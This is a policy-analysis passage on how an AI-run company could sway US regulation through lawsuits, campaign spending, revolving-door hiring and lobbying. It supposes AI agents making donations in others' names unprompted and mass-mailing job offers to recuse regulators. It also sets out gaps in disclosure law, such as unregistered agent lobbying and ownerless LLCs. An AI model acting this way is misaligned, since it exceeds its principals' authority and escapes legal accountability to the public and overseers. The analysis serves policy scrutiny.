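Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, meaning that the rule they challenge injures them and a ruling could help. A heater seller has standing to challenge a heater rule, but a company that exists only on paper would probably lack it. Anyone creating firms to exploit Corner Post would therefore have to run real businesses, which AI agents can increasingly do.

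Courts also have limited capacity. Federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year, and only Congress can add permanent federal judges. Shah and Levy found that cases without lawyers take about as long as before, but that by mid-2025 they produced more than twice as much paperwork per court in their first 180 days. Delay helps a challenger only if the judge has paused the rule, since otherwise it remains in force during the case.

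The strictest limit on an AI-run firm is that it can't represent itself in federal court. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), a case about whether a prisoners' association could sue without paying court fees, the Supreme Court noted that for nearly two centuries corporations had been able to appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. The immigration applicants in Vermont could file AI-drafted papers themselves because they were individuals. Someone who ran a heater business in his own name could do the same, but would be personally liable for its debts.

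The lawyer may refuse the case, and one who takes it must sign the papers and make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law behind them. A lawyer who only lends a name takes a serious risk. In another New York case, described in National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. One filing still contained a chatbot's line introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court imposed a joint financial penalty on the lawyer and his client, referred the lawyer to a grievance committee and restricted related suits in every federal district court. When more AI-written motions followed, it sanctioned them again in June 2026.

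But the rule does not require the lawyer to do the drafting. In the heater example, a lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year could handle about six challenges alone. If AI did the reading and drafting, the same lawyer could handle 50, so the heater firm's ten suits would take up a fifth of one lawyer's year.

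## Campaign money

Spending on an election can take even less of a professional's time than suing an agency. A company that wants to advertise in a congressional race needs money, somebody to make and place the ads, and a few federal forms. A profitable AI-run firm can spend as much as a rival with a thousand employees. Federal law limits where the money can go, but nobody has fully worked out how those limits apply when software decides how to spend it.

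### Gifts to candidates

Since 1907, federal law has banned corporations from giving money to candidates for federal office. The ban depends on who pays, so it clearly covers an AI-run corporation. It also covers other things of value, including work. Individuals may volunteer for a campaign for as many hours as they like, but corporations have no such exemption. The space-heater firm's agents can draft an amendment for a legislator's office for free, but if they wrote ads for her campaign for free, the firm would be making an illegal contribution. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules, values donated services at the usual market price. It is unclear what that price would be for a speech that an AI wrote using three cents of computing.

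A corporation may set up a PAC and pay its running costs, but the money the PAC gives to candidates must come from voluntary donations, mainly by shareholders, managers and their families. If the heater firm had one owner and no staff, its PAC could raise little more than $5,000 a year, the most one person may give to a PAC. The owner could also give personally to candidates, up to $3,500 per candidate for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election in the 2026 cycle.

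The firm's legal form can also matter. Federal rules treat a gift from a limited liability company (LLC) as the owner's if the LLC has one human owner and has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation. An agent could push that owner over his contribution limit without his knowledge, and no court or election agency appears to have decided who would be at fault. State rules differ. Michigan bars corporations from giving to candidates but allows LLCs and partnerships to do so, according to Akin's *Michigan And Montana Vote To Curb Corporate Spending* (2026).

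### Citizens United and super PACs

Companies have much more freedom to spend on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Uncoordinated spending that supports or opposes a candidate is called an independent expenditure. In 2008 Citizens United, a conservative group, wanted to advertise its film attacking Hillary Clinton, who was then running for president. The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in the group's case effectively struck down the ban on independent spending by companies and unions, as Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *What to know about Hawaiʻi's efforts to limit corporate donations in politics* (2026) explains. The Court held that government may not restrict such spending "based on the speaker's corporate identity", as quoted in *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*, an analysis by the law firm Holtzman Vogel.

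Later in 2010, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to groups that only spend independently. These groups, known as super PACs, may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals as long as they give nothing to candidates. They have to report their donors, but some politically active nonprofits do not have to, and spending by those nonprofits is known as dark money.

The heater firm may therefore spend any amount on its own ads or give any amount to a super PAC. No court appears to have decided whether the Constitution protects election spending that only software chose. The majority in the ruling declined to consider the speaker's identity, which favors the firm. But it also described corporations as associations of citizens, and a firm with one owner who never looks at its accounts barely fits that description. A court would probably still treat the spending as the company's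 own, as it would a contract signed by the company's agents.

Independence may be harder to judge. If the heater firm's agent asked a campaign's agent which voters the campaign most needed to reach, and the firm then bought ads aimed at them, the two sides would probably have coordinated, even if no person had read the messages. The FEC's coordination rules were written for conversations between people, and neither the FEC nor a court appears to have applied them to messages between two AI agents.

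### Straw donors and foreign nationals

Federal law prohibits anyone, including a company, from making a contribution in another person's name, so an owner who has reached his contribution limit cannot legally have his agents pay 20 contractors to donate for him. Agents might also donate in other people's names without being told to, much as Mona, the café manager, wrote to officials under her colleagues' names. The heaviest penalties require a knowing and willful violation, and it is not settled whose knowledge would count if an agent made the donation and no person knew.

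Agents could also register a series of new companies and send super PAC money through them. The ban would apply if those companies only passed the money along, but probably not if each were a real business spending its own revenue. Investigators would therefore have to trace where the money came from.

Foreign nationals may not spend money on US elections, and an FEC regulation bars them from taking part, directly or indirectly, in a company's decisions about such spending. A language model is not a foreign national, since the term covers people, governments and organizations. But the FEC has allowed US subsidiaries of foreign companies to give money in state elections on condition that US citizens or permanent residents make the decisions. Read literally, that condition excludes a subsidiary that lets software make these decisions.

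Suppose instead that an American owns the heater firm and its agents run on a French or Chinese model. Building the model probably does not count as taking part in the firm's decisions, though the question would be harder if the developer had trained it to favor certain candidates. A foreign engineer who wrote the agents' instructions on whom to support would be taking part. These are guesses about how the rule would apply, because the FEC has not ruled on any of these cases.

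### Why companies give so little

Suppose a senator on the right committee could add the 1,500-watt exemption to the heater bill, saving the firm $720,000 over five years. In McKay's study, contributions were associated with a 19-point rise in a group's chance of getting an amendment it wanted. If the firm's owner could buy that rise for $7,000, the most he can give one candidate, the rise would be worth $136,800. Even if only one such amendment in ten became law, he would get back almost twice his contribution on average.

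If gifts paid this well, companies would give far more than they do. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) found that individuals, rather than interest groups, supplied most campaign money, and that giving had not risen as a share of the economy in more than a century. Only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy votes. After the three accounted for differences among legislators and their constituents, money had little relationship to how legislators voted. They concluded that people give mostly because they like taking part in politics. On this view, the gifts themselves would explain only part of McKay's 19 points.

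An AI-run firm has no such taste for politics. If its agents cared only about profit and the 2003 analysis is right, the firm would give less than other companies. But its agents could search thousands of bills for the few provisions that one legislator could change quietly, which is where McKay thinks contributions are most likely to work. The 2003 analysis mostly covered public votes, so it is weak evidence about such provisions.

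The analysis also came before Citizens United. In 2024, outside groups spent more than $4 billion on federal elections, almost 12 times as much as in 2008, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio. That is still tiny compared with a federal budget of nearly $7 trillion, so the puzzle remains.

### Money and meetings

Contributions may buy access to legislators' offices more reliably than they buy votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, report an experiment in which a political organization tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and some of its members who lived in the districts and had donated to campaigns. The organization randomly chose which offices to tell that the guests were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told.

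Because the offices that knew were chosen at random, the result can't be explained by donors giving to their friends, as McKay's figures might be. The result does not show that the meetings changed any policy.

The guests in the experiment were people who could meet a chief of staff in person. If the heater firm gave $50,000 to a super PAC, the office might be just as willing to meet, but the firm would have to send someone, such as its owner or a lobbyist. An owner who donated personally and lived in the district would be most like the guests in the experiment, though he would need to know enough about switches to use the half hour well.

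### The 2026 midterms

The AI industry is an example of a well-funded interest using this channel. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, plus a nonprofit that can run issue ads without naming its donors. Its main rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic.

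Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both spent much less than Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $166 million, and Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

Much more AI money went into primaries, where few people vote and many candidates are little known, than into close general election races. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analyzed FEC records for the Intercept. According to a summary of that analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

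The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. The Intercept reports a lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost in June even though the AI money on his side was nearly double the AI money against him, so the race is poor evidence that the bigger spender wins.

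The overall results are also hard to interpret. By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, and two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. It did worse in close races. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, its Republican arm spent more than $500,000 on each of two House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, who both lost. The $4.8 million backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in several states who won by campaigning against data centers and the technology industry.

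Leading the Future may have aimed less to win seats than to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that this was its goal, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If a state legislator saw what happened to Bores and quietly dropped a bill, election results would not show it. But the threat did not work on everyone. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with help from Public First.

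People directed all of this spending. Two political consultants, the Republican Zac Moffatt and the Democrat Josh Vlasto, lead Leading the Future, and its donors decide whether to keep giving. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation in September. An AI-run firm could copy the mechanics of this spending, but it might share the AI industry's unpopularity. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good, and a candidate might not want an AI-run company listed among the donors to groups that support her.

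### Taking the power away in Montana and Hawaii

Two states have passed laws that would close most of this channel to companies. The laws rely on a theory from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, that a state can stop granting corporations the power to spend on elections because they have only the powers a state grants them. A company would then have no use for the right that Citizens United protects, because, as the think tank puts it, "without the power to do so, the right to do so has no meaning" (quoted in KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics*, 2026).

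Hawaii's governor signed the first such law, Act 11, on May 14, 2026. From July 1, 2027, the act, *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (Hawaii Legislature, 2026), bars corporations and similar entities from paying or contributing "money or anything of value" to support or oppose candidates, parties or ballot measures. It also covers out-of-state companies, treating any that finance election activity in Hawaii as doing business there. If a court strikes down or limits the out-of-state coverage, the whole act becomes invalid, so that local companies are not the only ones bound.

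Montana's voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, on November 3, 2026, with about 65% in favor. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it. A company that violates the measure loses the privileges Montana grants it, including limited liability, and can recover them only after giving up the amount it spent and meeting other conditions, according to Skadden's *Michigan And Montana Voters Approve Ballot Measures Further Restricting Corporate Political Spending* (2026). Skadden thinks the wording may also cover money for federal races in Montana.

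Neither law mentions AI, but both bind the company whether people or software make its decisions, so a judge could apply them to the heater firm without deciding whether software can speak. Losing limited liability would also be a bigger threat than a fine to an owner who has put little money into the business, because creditors could pursue him personally.

But the laws do not restrict individuals, so the owner could take the profits out and give the money himself. According to UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*, Musk may still spend as an individual under Montana's law, though Tesla and SpaceX may not. Hawaii's act also exempts bona fide news and commentary, including on blogs, unless a candidate, party or political committee controls the outlet. An AI-run firm could publish a great deal of commentary about candidates for almost nothing. If a heater company's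 software wrote a blog to defeat one senator, a court would have to decide whether the blog was bona fide commentary.

The laws may not last long enough for that to matter. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on Citizens United to strike down Montana's 1912 ban on corporate election spending (Thomas 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). Bradley Smith, a former Republican member of the FEC, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that the laws' supporters think they can ignore a ruling through "semantic lawyerly tricks". But Greenwood, a scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*, thinks even this Supreme Court would hesitate to turn corporate law into a First Amendment question.

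Opponents of Montana's measure filed the first lawsuit on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). By December the measure faced three challenges, and the state's attorney general had said he would not defend it. Two suits are pending against Hawaii's act, one of them from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The judge held a hearing on the other suit in October but had not ruled on either by mid-November, according to Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026), published by a group that supports the law.

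Even if both laws survive, much of the money would probably still reach elections in other ways. Justin Levitt, who studies campaign finance law at Loyola Law School, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that wealthy individuals spend far more than companies do. But Jeff Mangan, who led the Montana campaign, expects some big donors to hold back once their own names are on the ads, according to MTPR's *'Montana Plan' ballot initiative aims to end dark money spending in Montana* (2026).

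### Signatures and treasurers

Where company spending on campaigns remains legal, an AI-run firm needs profit and a legal person to spend it, far more than labor or friends in government. The easiest method is to give money to an existing super PAC, which already has consultants, ad buyers and lawyers. Nobody at the heater firm would have to know a politician, and its agents could choose the super PAC from public filings.

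When a firm reports an independent expenditure on its own ads to the FEC, somebody has to certify, under penalty of perjury, whether the spending was coordinated with a candidate. If the firm sets up a super PAC, the committee must have a treasurer and cannot raise or spend money while the post is empty. No court or election agency appears to have decided whether software could hold the post. Since a treasurer can be personally liable for knowing violations, a human is the safe choice, but that person doesn't need political connections. Some professionals serve as treasurer for many committees at once.

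A treasurer also has to check incoming contributions for signs that they are illegal, including signs that a foreign national was involved. If a heater company with no employees sent $50,000, a careful treasurer would want to know who decided to send it, and might return the money if nobody could give a name.

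## Jobs for officials, personal ties and shared outlook

A regulator who hears from the heater firm will want to know who is behind it, just as a super PAC's treasurer would. Firms often deal with this by hiring someone the regulator already knows. Former officials can sell clients access to their old colleagues. Serving officials can go easy on firms that might hire them later, and regulators can come to see an issue as the industry does because they spend so much time with its people. An AI-run firm could pay for access, but few officials would hope for a career there, and it has no staff for regulators to get to know.

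### Selling access

People who had worked in the federal government brought in 56% of US lobbying firms' revenue from 1998 to 2008, according to *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010). Lobbyists tend to say that clients pay them for their ability and expertise, while critics say that clients pay for their friends in government. A former Senate aide usually has both, so her fees alone don't show which one clients are paying for.

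Blanes i Vidal and his co-authors separated the value of expertise from the value of connections by looking at what happened to lobbyists when a senator they had once worked for left office. Such a lobbyist still knows as much about tax law, but no longer has an old boss in the Senate. They compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the departure with the revenue of lobbyists whose old bosses, from the same party and chamber, had stayed. Revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. It had been steady until the senator left, dropped within six months, and was still about 20% lower three years later.

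The size of the drop depended on the senator's power. It was 36% for lobbyists whose senator had served on the Finance Committee and 31% for those whose senator had served on Appropriations. There was no measurable drop for those whose senator had served on neither. Losing an old boss in the House made little difference unless he sat on Ways and Means, which writes tax law.

The 24% figure reflects knowledge as well as trust. A former aide knows what worries her old boss and which colleagues he listens to, and that knowledge loses its value when he retires. AI agents could learn some of it from his votes and speeches. Revenue also measures only what clients paid, and they may have overestimated what they were buying.

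Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know*, used data on about 37,000 lobbyists to test whether clients pay for connections or knowledge. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had given money to his campaign, then tracked what happened when politicians changed committees. Lobbyists often took up the new subjects of politicians they were connected to. If clients paid only for knowledge, a health care lobbyist would stay with health care when a politician she knew moved to a defense committee. The overlap between a lobbyist's new issues and a politician's was 17% to 77% higher when the two were connected, depending on the method.

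Expertise mattered too. About 26% of the specialists connected to a typical politician came from the other party, compared with about 17% of the nonspecialists. Politicians seem more willing to listen to an opponent who knows the subject.

Clients paid more for connections than for expertise, however. The average lobbying contract report in the data was worth $63,200. Reports were worth 8% to 10% more when the team included somebody connected to a relevant politician, but only 3% to 5% more when it included a relevant specialist. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much individual lobbyists added, connections usually still raised a lobbyist's value and specialization did not. Specialists also did not earn more when Congress became busy with their issue, because nonspecialists took on the extra work, which suggests that expertise was fairly easy to replace even before AI.

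Lobbying firms also gain when their own people go into government. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) identified 815 lobbyists who made this move between 2001 and 2020. Their old firms' revenue rose by 36%, or roughly $320,000 a year, and most of the increase came from existing clients. A job in Congress was worth about twice as much to the firm as one in an agency. More than a third of these lobbyists later registered as lobbyists again, and over half of those went back to the same firm. An earlier draft, *Lobbyists as Government Employees* (Egerod and McCrain, 2018), looked at 35 firms whose lobbyists joined the first Trump administration. Firms whose lobbyists had donated to Democrats gained most, probably because they had few other connections in the new government. The size of the average gain is uncertain, as the draft's estimates ranged from 21% to 65%.

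An AI-run firm has no lobbyist to send into government, but it can hire a lobbying firm that has one. Evidence from the European Union suggests that this would work better than putting a former official on its own payroll. The European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with outside groups, and researchers used those records to follow 58 organizations that together hired 32 former EU officials and politicians. An organization's chance of getting a meeting in a given month rose by about five percentage points after it hired a former Commission official, though that could easily be chance. For lobbying firms the rise was about 18 points. The hires also briefly helped with getting meetings on broad subjects that the Commission had not yet written a proposal about. With so few hires, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect for ordinary companies.

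### Favors for a future employer

Some of the best evidence that the hope of a future job can affect official decisions comes from patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Inventors usually apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners and advertise it. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at as much as $160,000.

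Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve 67 of a firm's 100 applications would approve 76 to 79 if that firm later hired her. Those patents also gave the inventor broader rights, and later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, a common sign of lower quality. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not have picked out their future employers' best work.

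An examiner might grant a firm more patents because she admires it, and later join it for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested for this and found two patterns that admiration would not explain well. The increase in grant rates for examiners' future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years when private employers were hiring strongly and 7.4 points in other years. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where graduates often want to live, while examiners who stayed showed no such preference.

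The leniency also extended to firms that never hired the examiner. Firms in the same ZIP code as her future employer received half or more of the benefit, perhaps because she did not know which of them would have a vacancy. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding, or just a habit of politeness toward possible employers, would produce the same figures as an explicit deal.

The heater firm could gain from this without hiring anyone. If it wanted a patent on a new thermostat, its agents could find out which law firms often hire examiners and apply through one of them. The examiner would be trying to please the law firm, so it would hardly matter who owned the thermostat. But the heater firm could not choose its examiner, so it would gain only if the application reached one who hoped to join that law firm or another nearby.

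Job hopes seem to have the opposite effect on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured how tough the lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyers charged the company's chief executive.

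SEC lawyers who went on to firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Those whose next firm ranked at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% more in damages than those whose next firm ranked at the median. The most likely explanation is that a hard-fought case shows future employers how good the lawyer is. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency, but only on some measures.

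The study had no data on cases that the SEC investigated and then dropped, where a favor would be easiest to hide. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*). *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on whether departing staff have weakened the SEC as inconclusive.

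The results for examiners and SEC lawyers may both be right. As deHaan and colleagues explain, the effect of a future job depends on why the employer wants the official. She has reason to show her skill by being tough if the employer values that skill, but reason to be agreeable if it wants her influence over former colleagues. An AI-run firm can already analyze regulations cheaply, so it would hire a former official mainly for her contacts. Officials who hoped for a job at such a firm would therefore have more reason to be lenient than those who hoped to join a law firm that fights the SEC.

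### What an AI-run firm could offer

There appear to be no reported cases of an AI-run firm offering a job to a regulator. Such a firm could offer a salary, a consulting contract, a seat on its board, shares, or a title with few duties. All of these cost money, and a small firm may not be able to afford them.

Suppose an engineer at the agency earns $130,000 a year, and the heater firm could attract her with $190,000. Over five years she would cost the firm $950,000, more than the $720,000 the switch rule would cost it. Even if hiring her were certain to stop the rule, the firm would lose money unless she was useful in other ways. A law firm with 20 clients could spread her salary among them at $9,500 a year each. A part-time consulting contract at $30,000 a year would suit the heater firm better, and she could sign similar contracts with other companies.

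The engineer would also have to believe that the job would exist when she wanted it. If she expected to leave government in two years and stay in her next job for five, the extra $60,000 a year would be worth $300,000. If she saw only a one-in-three chance that the heater firm would still be in business and willing to hire her, the prospect would be worth $100,000. Law firms that have hired examiners for decades don't have to promise anything, but an AI-run firm would, and it could not put the promise in a contract because paying an official for a decision is bribery whether the money comes now or later.

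Money also does not fully explain where officials go. Lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders need many of the same skills as SEC lawyers, and one leading firm of this kind brings in about as much revenue per lawyer as the leading defense firms. Yet SEC lawyers do not move to such firms, according to ProMarket. The firms may pay newcomers less than that revenue suggests, or may not want former SEC staff. But government lawyers do move to private firms that sue wrongdoers in other fields, such as civil rights and environmental law, so something besides the type of work seems to keep SEC lawyers away. The prestige of the big defense firms is a plausible reason. Of the lawyers whom deHaan and colleagues traced, 58% were still at the SEC when the study ended, even though private firms generally pay more.

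Apart from pay, an AI-run firm would mostly compare badly with a big law firm as an employer. It would have no senior partners to learn from and no higher post to be promoted to. A former regulator's old colleagues might also think less of her for joining, which would reduce the value of the contacts the firm was paying for. One advantage is that a firm without an office could let people work from anywhere. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research finding that location matters most to workers choosing between similar jobs.

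These disadvantages might shrink if AI-run firms became common. Examiners were lenient toward a whole neighborhood of possible employers, so officials might also be lenient toward AI-run firms in general if many such firms regularly gave former regulators well-paid contracts. Each firm could then benefit from the others' hiring without paying for any of its own.

### Rules on changing sides

Two federal criminal statutes limit these arrangements in the United States. The first, 18 U.S.C. 207, restricts former officials. Someone who worked personally and substantially on a particular case, contract or application in the executive branch may never contact the government on another party's behalf to influence that matter. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency on any subject for a set period after leaving, usually one year. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress,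 and former House members and senior congressional staff must wait one.

The permanent ban generally does not cover rules that apply to a whole industry. If the agency engineer was not senior enough for the cooling-off period, she could write the test for the heater switch, resign, and call her old colleagues about it the next week on the heater firm's behalf. Some former SEC staff do return this quickly. They must file a notice if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. According to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door*, they filed 789 notices in five years, some within days.

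A former official may give advice during the cooling-off period as long as she does not contact the agency herself. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted that he could still help the firm's clients "behind-the-scenes". This exception would suit an AI-run firm, because a former official could tell its agents which arguments had worked inside the agency and which engineer doubted the test, and the agents could use that advice in every letter the firm sent. The letters could not carry her name, however, so the firm would have to wait a year to use her reputation.

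The cooling-off period takes away more than one year's income. The Senate results show that a lobbyist's connection lasts only as long as her old boss stays in office. If he has two years left when she resigns, a one-year ban takes up half the time she could have used the connection. Blanes i Vidal and his co-authors think such bans could therefore make lobbying much less attractive to staff. Tabakovic and Wollmann are more cautious, because a ban could also discourage talented people from working for the government.

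The second statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, covers people who still work in the executive branch. Unless an exemption applies, an official may not take part in a matter that would affect the finances of a company in which she owns shares or with which she is negotiating for a job. Such matters include rules aimed at a single industry, such as heater makers. The government's ethics regulations require her to step aside even earlier, as soon as she responds to an approach about a job with anything other than a refusal, even "perhaps next year."

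An AI-run firm could abuse this rule. Its agents could send a friendly offer of a well-paid job to every engineer working on the heater switch. Only those who showed interest would have to leave the project, but the agency might lose its best expert on the test. A human recruiter could do the same, but an agent could write to hundreds of officials in an hour and tailor each offer to the recipient's career. If investigators found records that the firm had chosen people in order to get them off the project, they would have strong evidence of intent. It would be harder to say who was guilty if an agent had thought of the plan and no person had read the messages.

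### Shared outlook

Regulators can favor an industry without expecting anything in return. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they identify with, people whose status they respect and people they know socially. He expects this to matter most when an issue is complicated and both sides have reasonable arguments, because a regulator then has little else on which to base a decision. His main example is banking before the 2008 financial crisis, when many regulators shared the banks' confidence in complex financial products.

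Cultural capture is hard to prove, because a regulator who agrees with an industry may simply find its arguments convincing. If private practice gave lawyers its outlook, those who came to the SEC from private firms should have been more lenient than other SEC lawyers. In a small test, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two groups. But they had career histories for only part of the sample, and a shared outlook might affect which cases the SEC brings more than how hard it fights them.

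The lobbying data fits Kwak's account better. Bertrand and colleagues found that 59% of the lobbyists connected to a typical member of Congress were nonspecialists from the member's own party, and only about 8% were specialists from the other party. So most of the lobbyists around a politician probably share many of his views, and few are in a good position to correct him on a technical question. But the researchers inferred connections from campaign donations, which are an imperfect guide to whom politicians talk to.

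An AI-run firm would find this channel the hardest to use. The heater firm has nobody who went to law school with the agency's general counsel or whose children play soccer with hers. It could pay for a conference or a dinner, but other people would do the talking there. A trade association could help, since its staff meet regulators for years and can pass on the industry's outlook, but that would be the outlook of heater companies in general. If most of those companies wanted a strict switch rule to keep cheap rivals out, the staff's friendships with regulators would hurt the firm.

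Officials may also absorb an outlook from the language models they use. Most of the models that Spangher and colleagues tested leaned toward government or industry, and an official who relied on such a model every day might pick up its leanings without meeting a lobbyist. That would be capture only if an industry had intended it, and the heater firm would have no control over the model.

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI advisers change officials' views over months of use, or whether officials who use AI companions grow attached to them in ways that affect their work. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues offer only a hint. The effect of a single conversation with an AI model shrank over the following months, but an official who consults the same model every morning would be exposed to its influence again before the effect faded. The company that trains the model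 would be best placed to use that influence, and it may also be lobbying the same official about AI rules.

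## The people an AI-run firm must hire or appoint

Some of the people an AI-run firm needs do not have to know anyone in government. US law requires a human at certain steps, such as a lawyer when a company sues an agency or a treasurer for a super PAC. These people are gatekeepers, meaning that the firm needs their cooperation for a political or legal act and they can refuse. Requiring a human does little good if the firm can easily find someone who never refuses.

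### Lawyers and signatories

Lawyers have the clearest duty to refuse. They need a state license, and the states base their rules of conduct largely on model rules from the American Bar Association. The model rules bar a lawyer from helping a client do something that she knows is criminal or fraudulent, and she must quit if the work would make her break the law. She may also quit if the client insists on something she finds repugnant. Since 2023 the model rules have required lawyers to look into the facts before they accept a client.

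These duties would not stop most of what the space-heater firm wants to do. For example, a lawyer may not sue just to cause delay, but she may file a suit with a plausible argument for a client who would welcome the delay.

The rules also assume that a company has people in charge. If a lawyer learns that an officer is planning something illegal that would seriously harm the company, she normally has to tell someone more senior, and the board if necessary. In the heater firm, the only person above the agents is the owner. If the plan was his idea, the lawyer has nobody else inside the firm to tell. She can still resign, and in serious cases she may warn outsiders.

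Other laws require a person to hold a post or sign a document. Directors of a Delaware corporation must be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*), though an LLC needs no directors. The chief executive and the finance chief of a company listed on a US stock exchange must certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A new company that wants a federal tax number must name a "responsible party", a human being who controls it. The Internal Revenue Service does not accept a nominee who only lends a name.

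None of these people has to approve of what the firm asks officials for. If the figures on a tax return are correct, the person who signs it has no reason to refuse, whatever the firm's agents are telling Congress.

### Lobbying without a lobbyist

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists, or their employers, to register, and to report their issues and income every quarter. The public can see from these reports what Microsoft, for instance, paid its Washington lobbyists. The act defines a lobbyist as an "individual" whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of their time working for that client on lobbying. A lobbying contact can be a call, letter or e-mail to a member of Congress, congressional staff or certain executive branch officials, but comments on a proposed rule do not count.

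In law, "individual" normally means a human being, and the Supreme Court read it that way in a 2012 case about a law against torture. So if the heater firm's agents sent 5,000 e-mails to congressional offices about the switch deadline, each could be a lobbying contact, but the firm would have no lobbyist. Read literally, the act would not require the firm to register, and there would be no public record of the campaign. Neither Congress nor a court appears to have settled the question.

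Even if an official argued that the owner was the real sender because he wrote the agents' instructions, the owner would be a lobbyist only if the firm paid him and he spent at least a fifth of his working time for it on lobbying. Writing the instructions might take him ten minutes. If the firm also hired an outside lobbyist, she or her employer would register and report her fees, but not necessarily the e-mails that the firm's own agents sent.

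Congress could replace "individual" with "person", which in law usually includes companies. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers lobbying for foreign governments and companies, already does this. But a firm using software could still avoid registering, because a company that lobbies through its own staff need not register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. If an e-mail costs three cents of computing, the firm could send 500,000 for $15,000. The 20% test has no obvious meaning for a program that writes an e-mail in seconds, so a limit on the number of contacts would probably work better.

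### Companies that software could run

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way for software to run a company that has no owner. Someone forms an LLC and writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits it to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then resigns as a member, the legal term for an LLC's owner, and the company goes on owning property and making contracts at the program's direction.

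Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set time, often 90 days, and scholars disagree about whether an operating agreement can override this rule. Two LLCs that own each other might avoid dissolution, since each would have a member. But a company with no human behind it could not name a responsible party to the tax authorities, and it would struggle to open a bank account. Without an owner, a firm that wants to influence regulators would also lack the one person a worried official could call.

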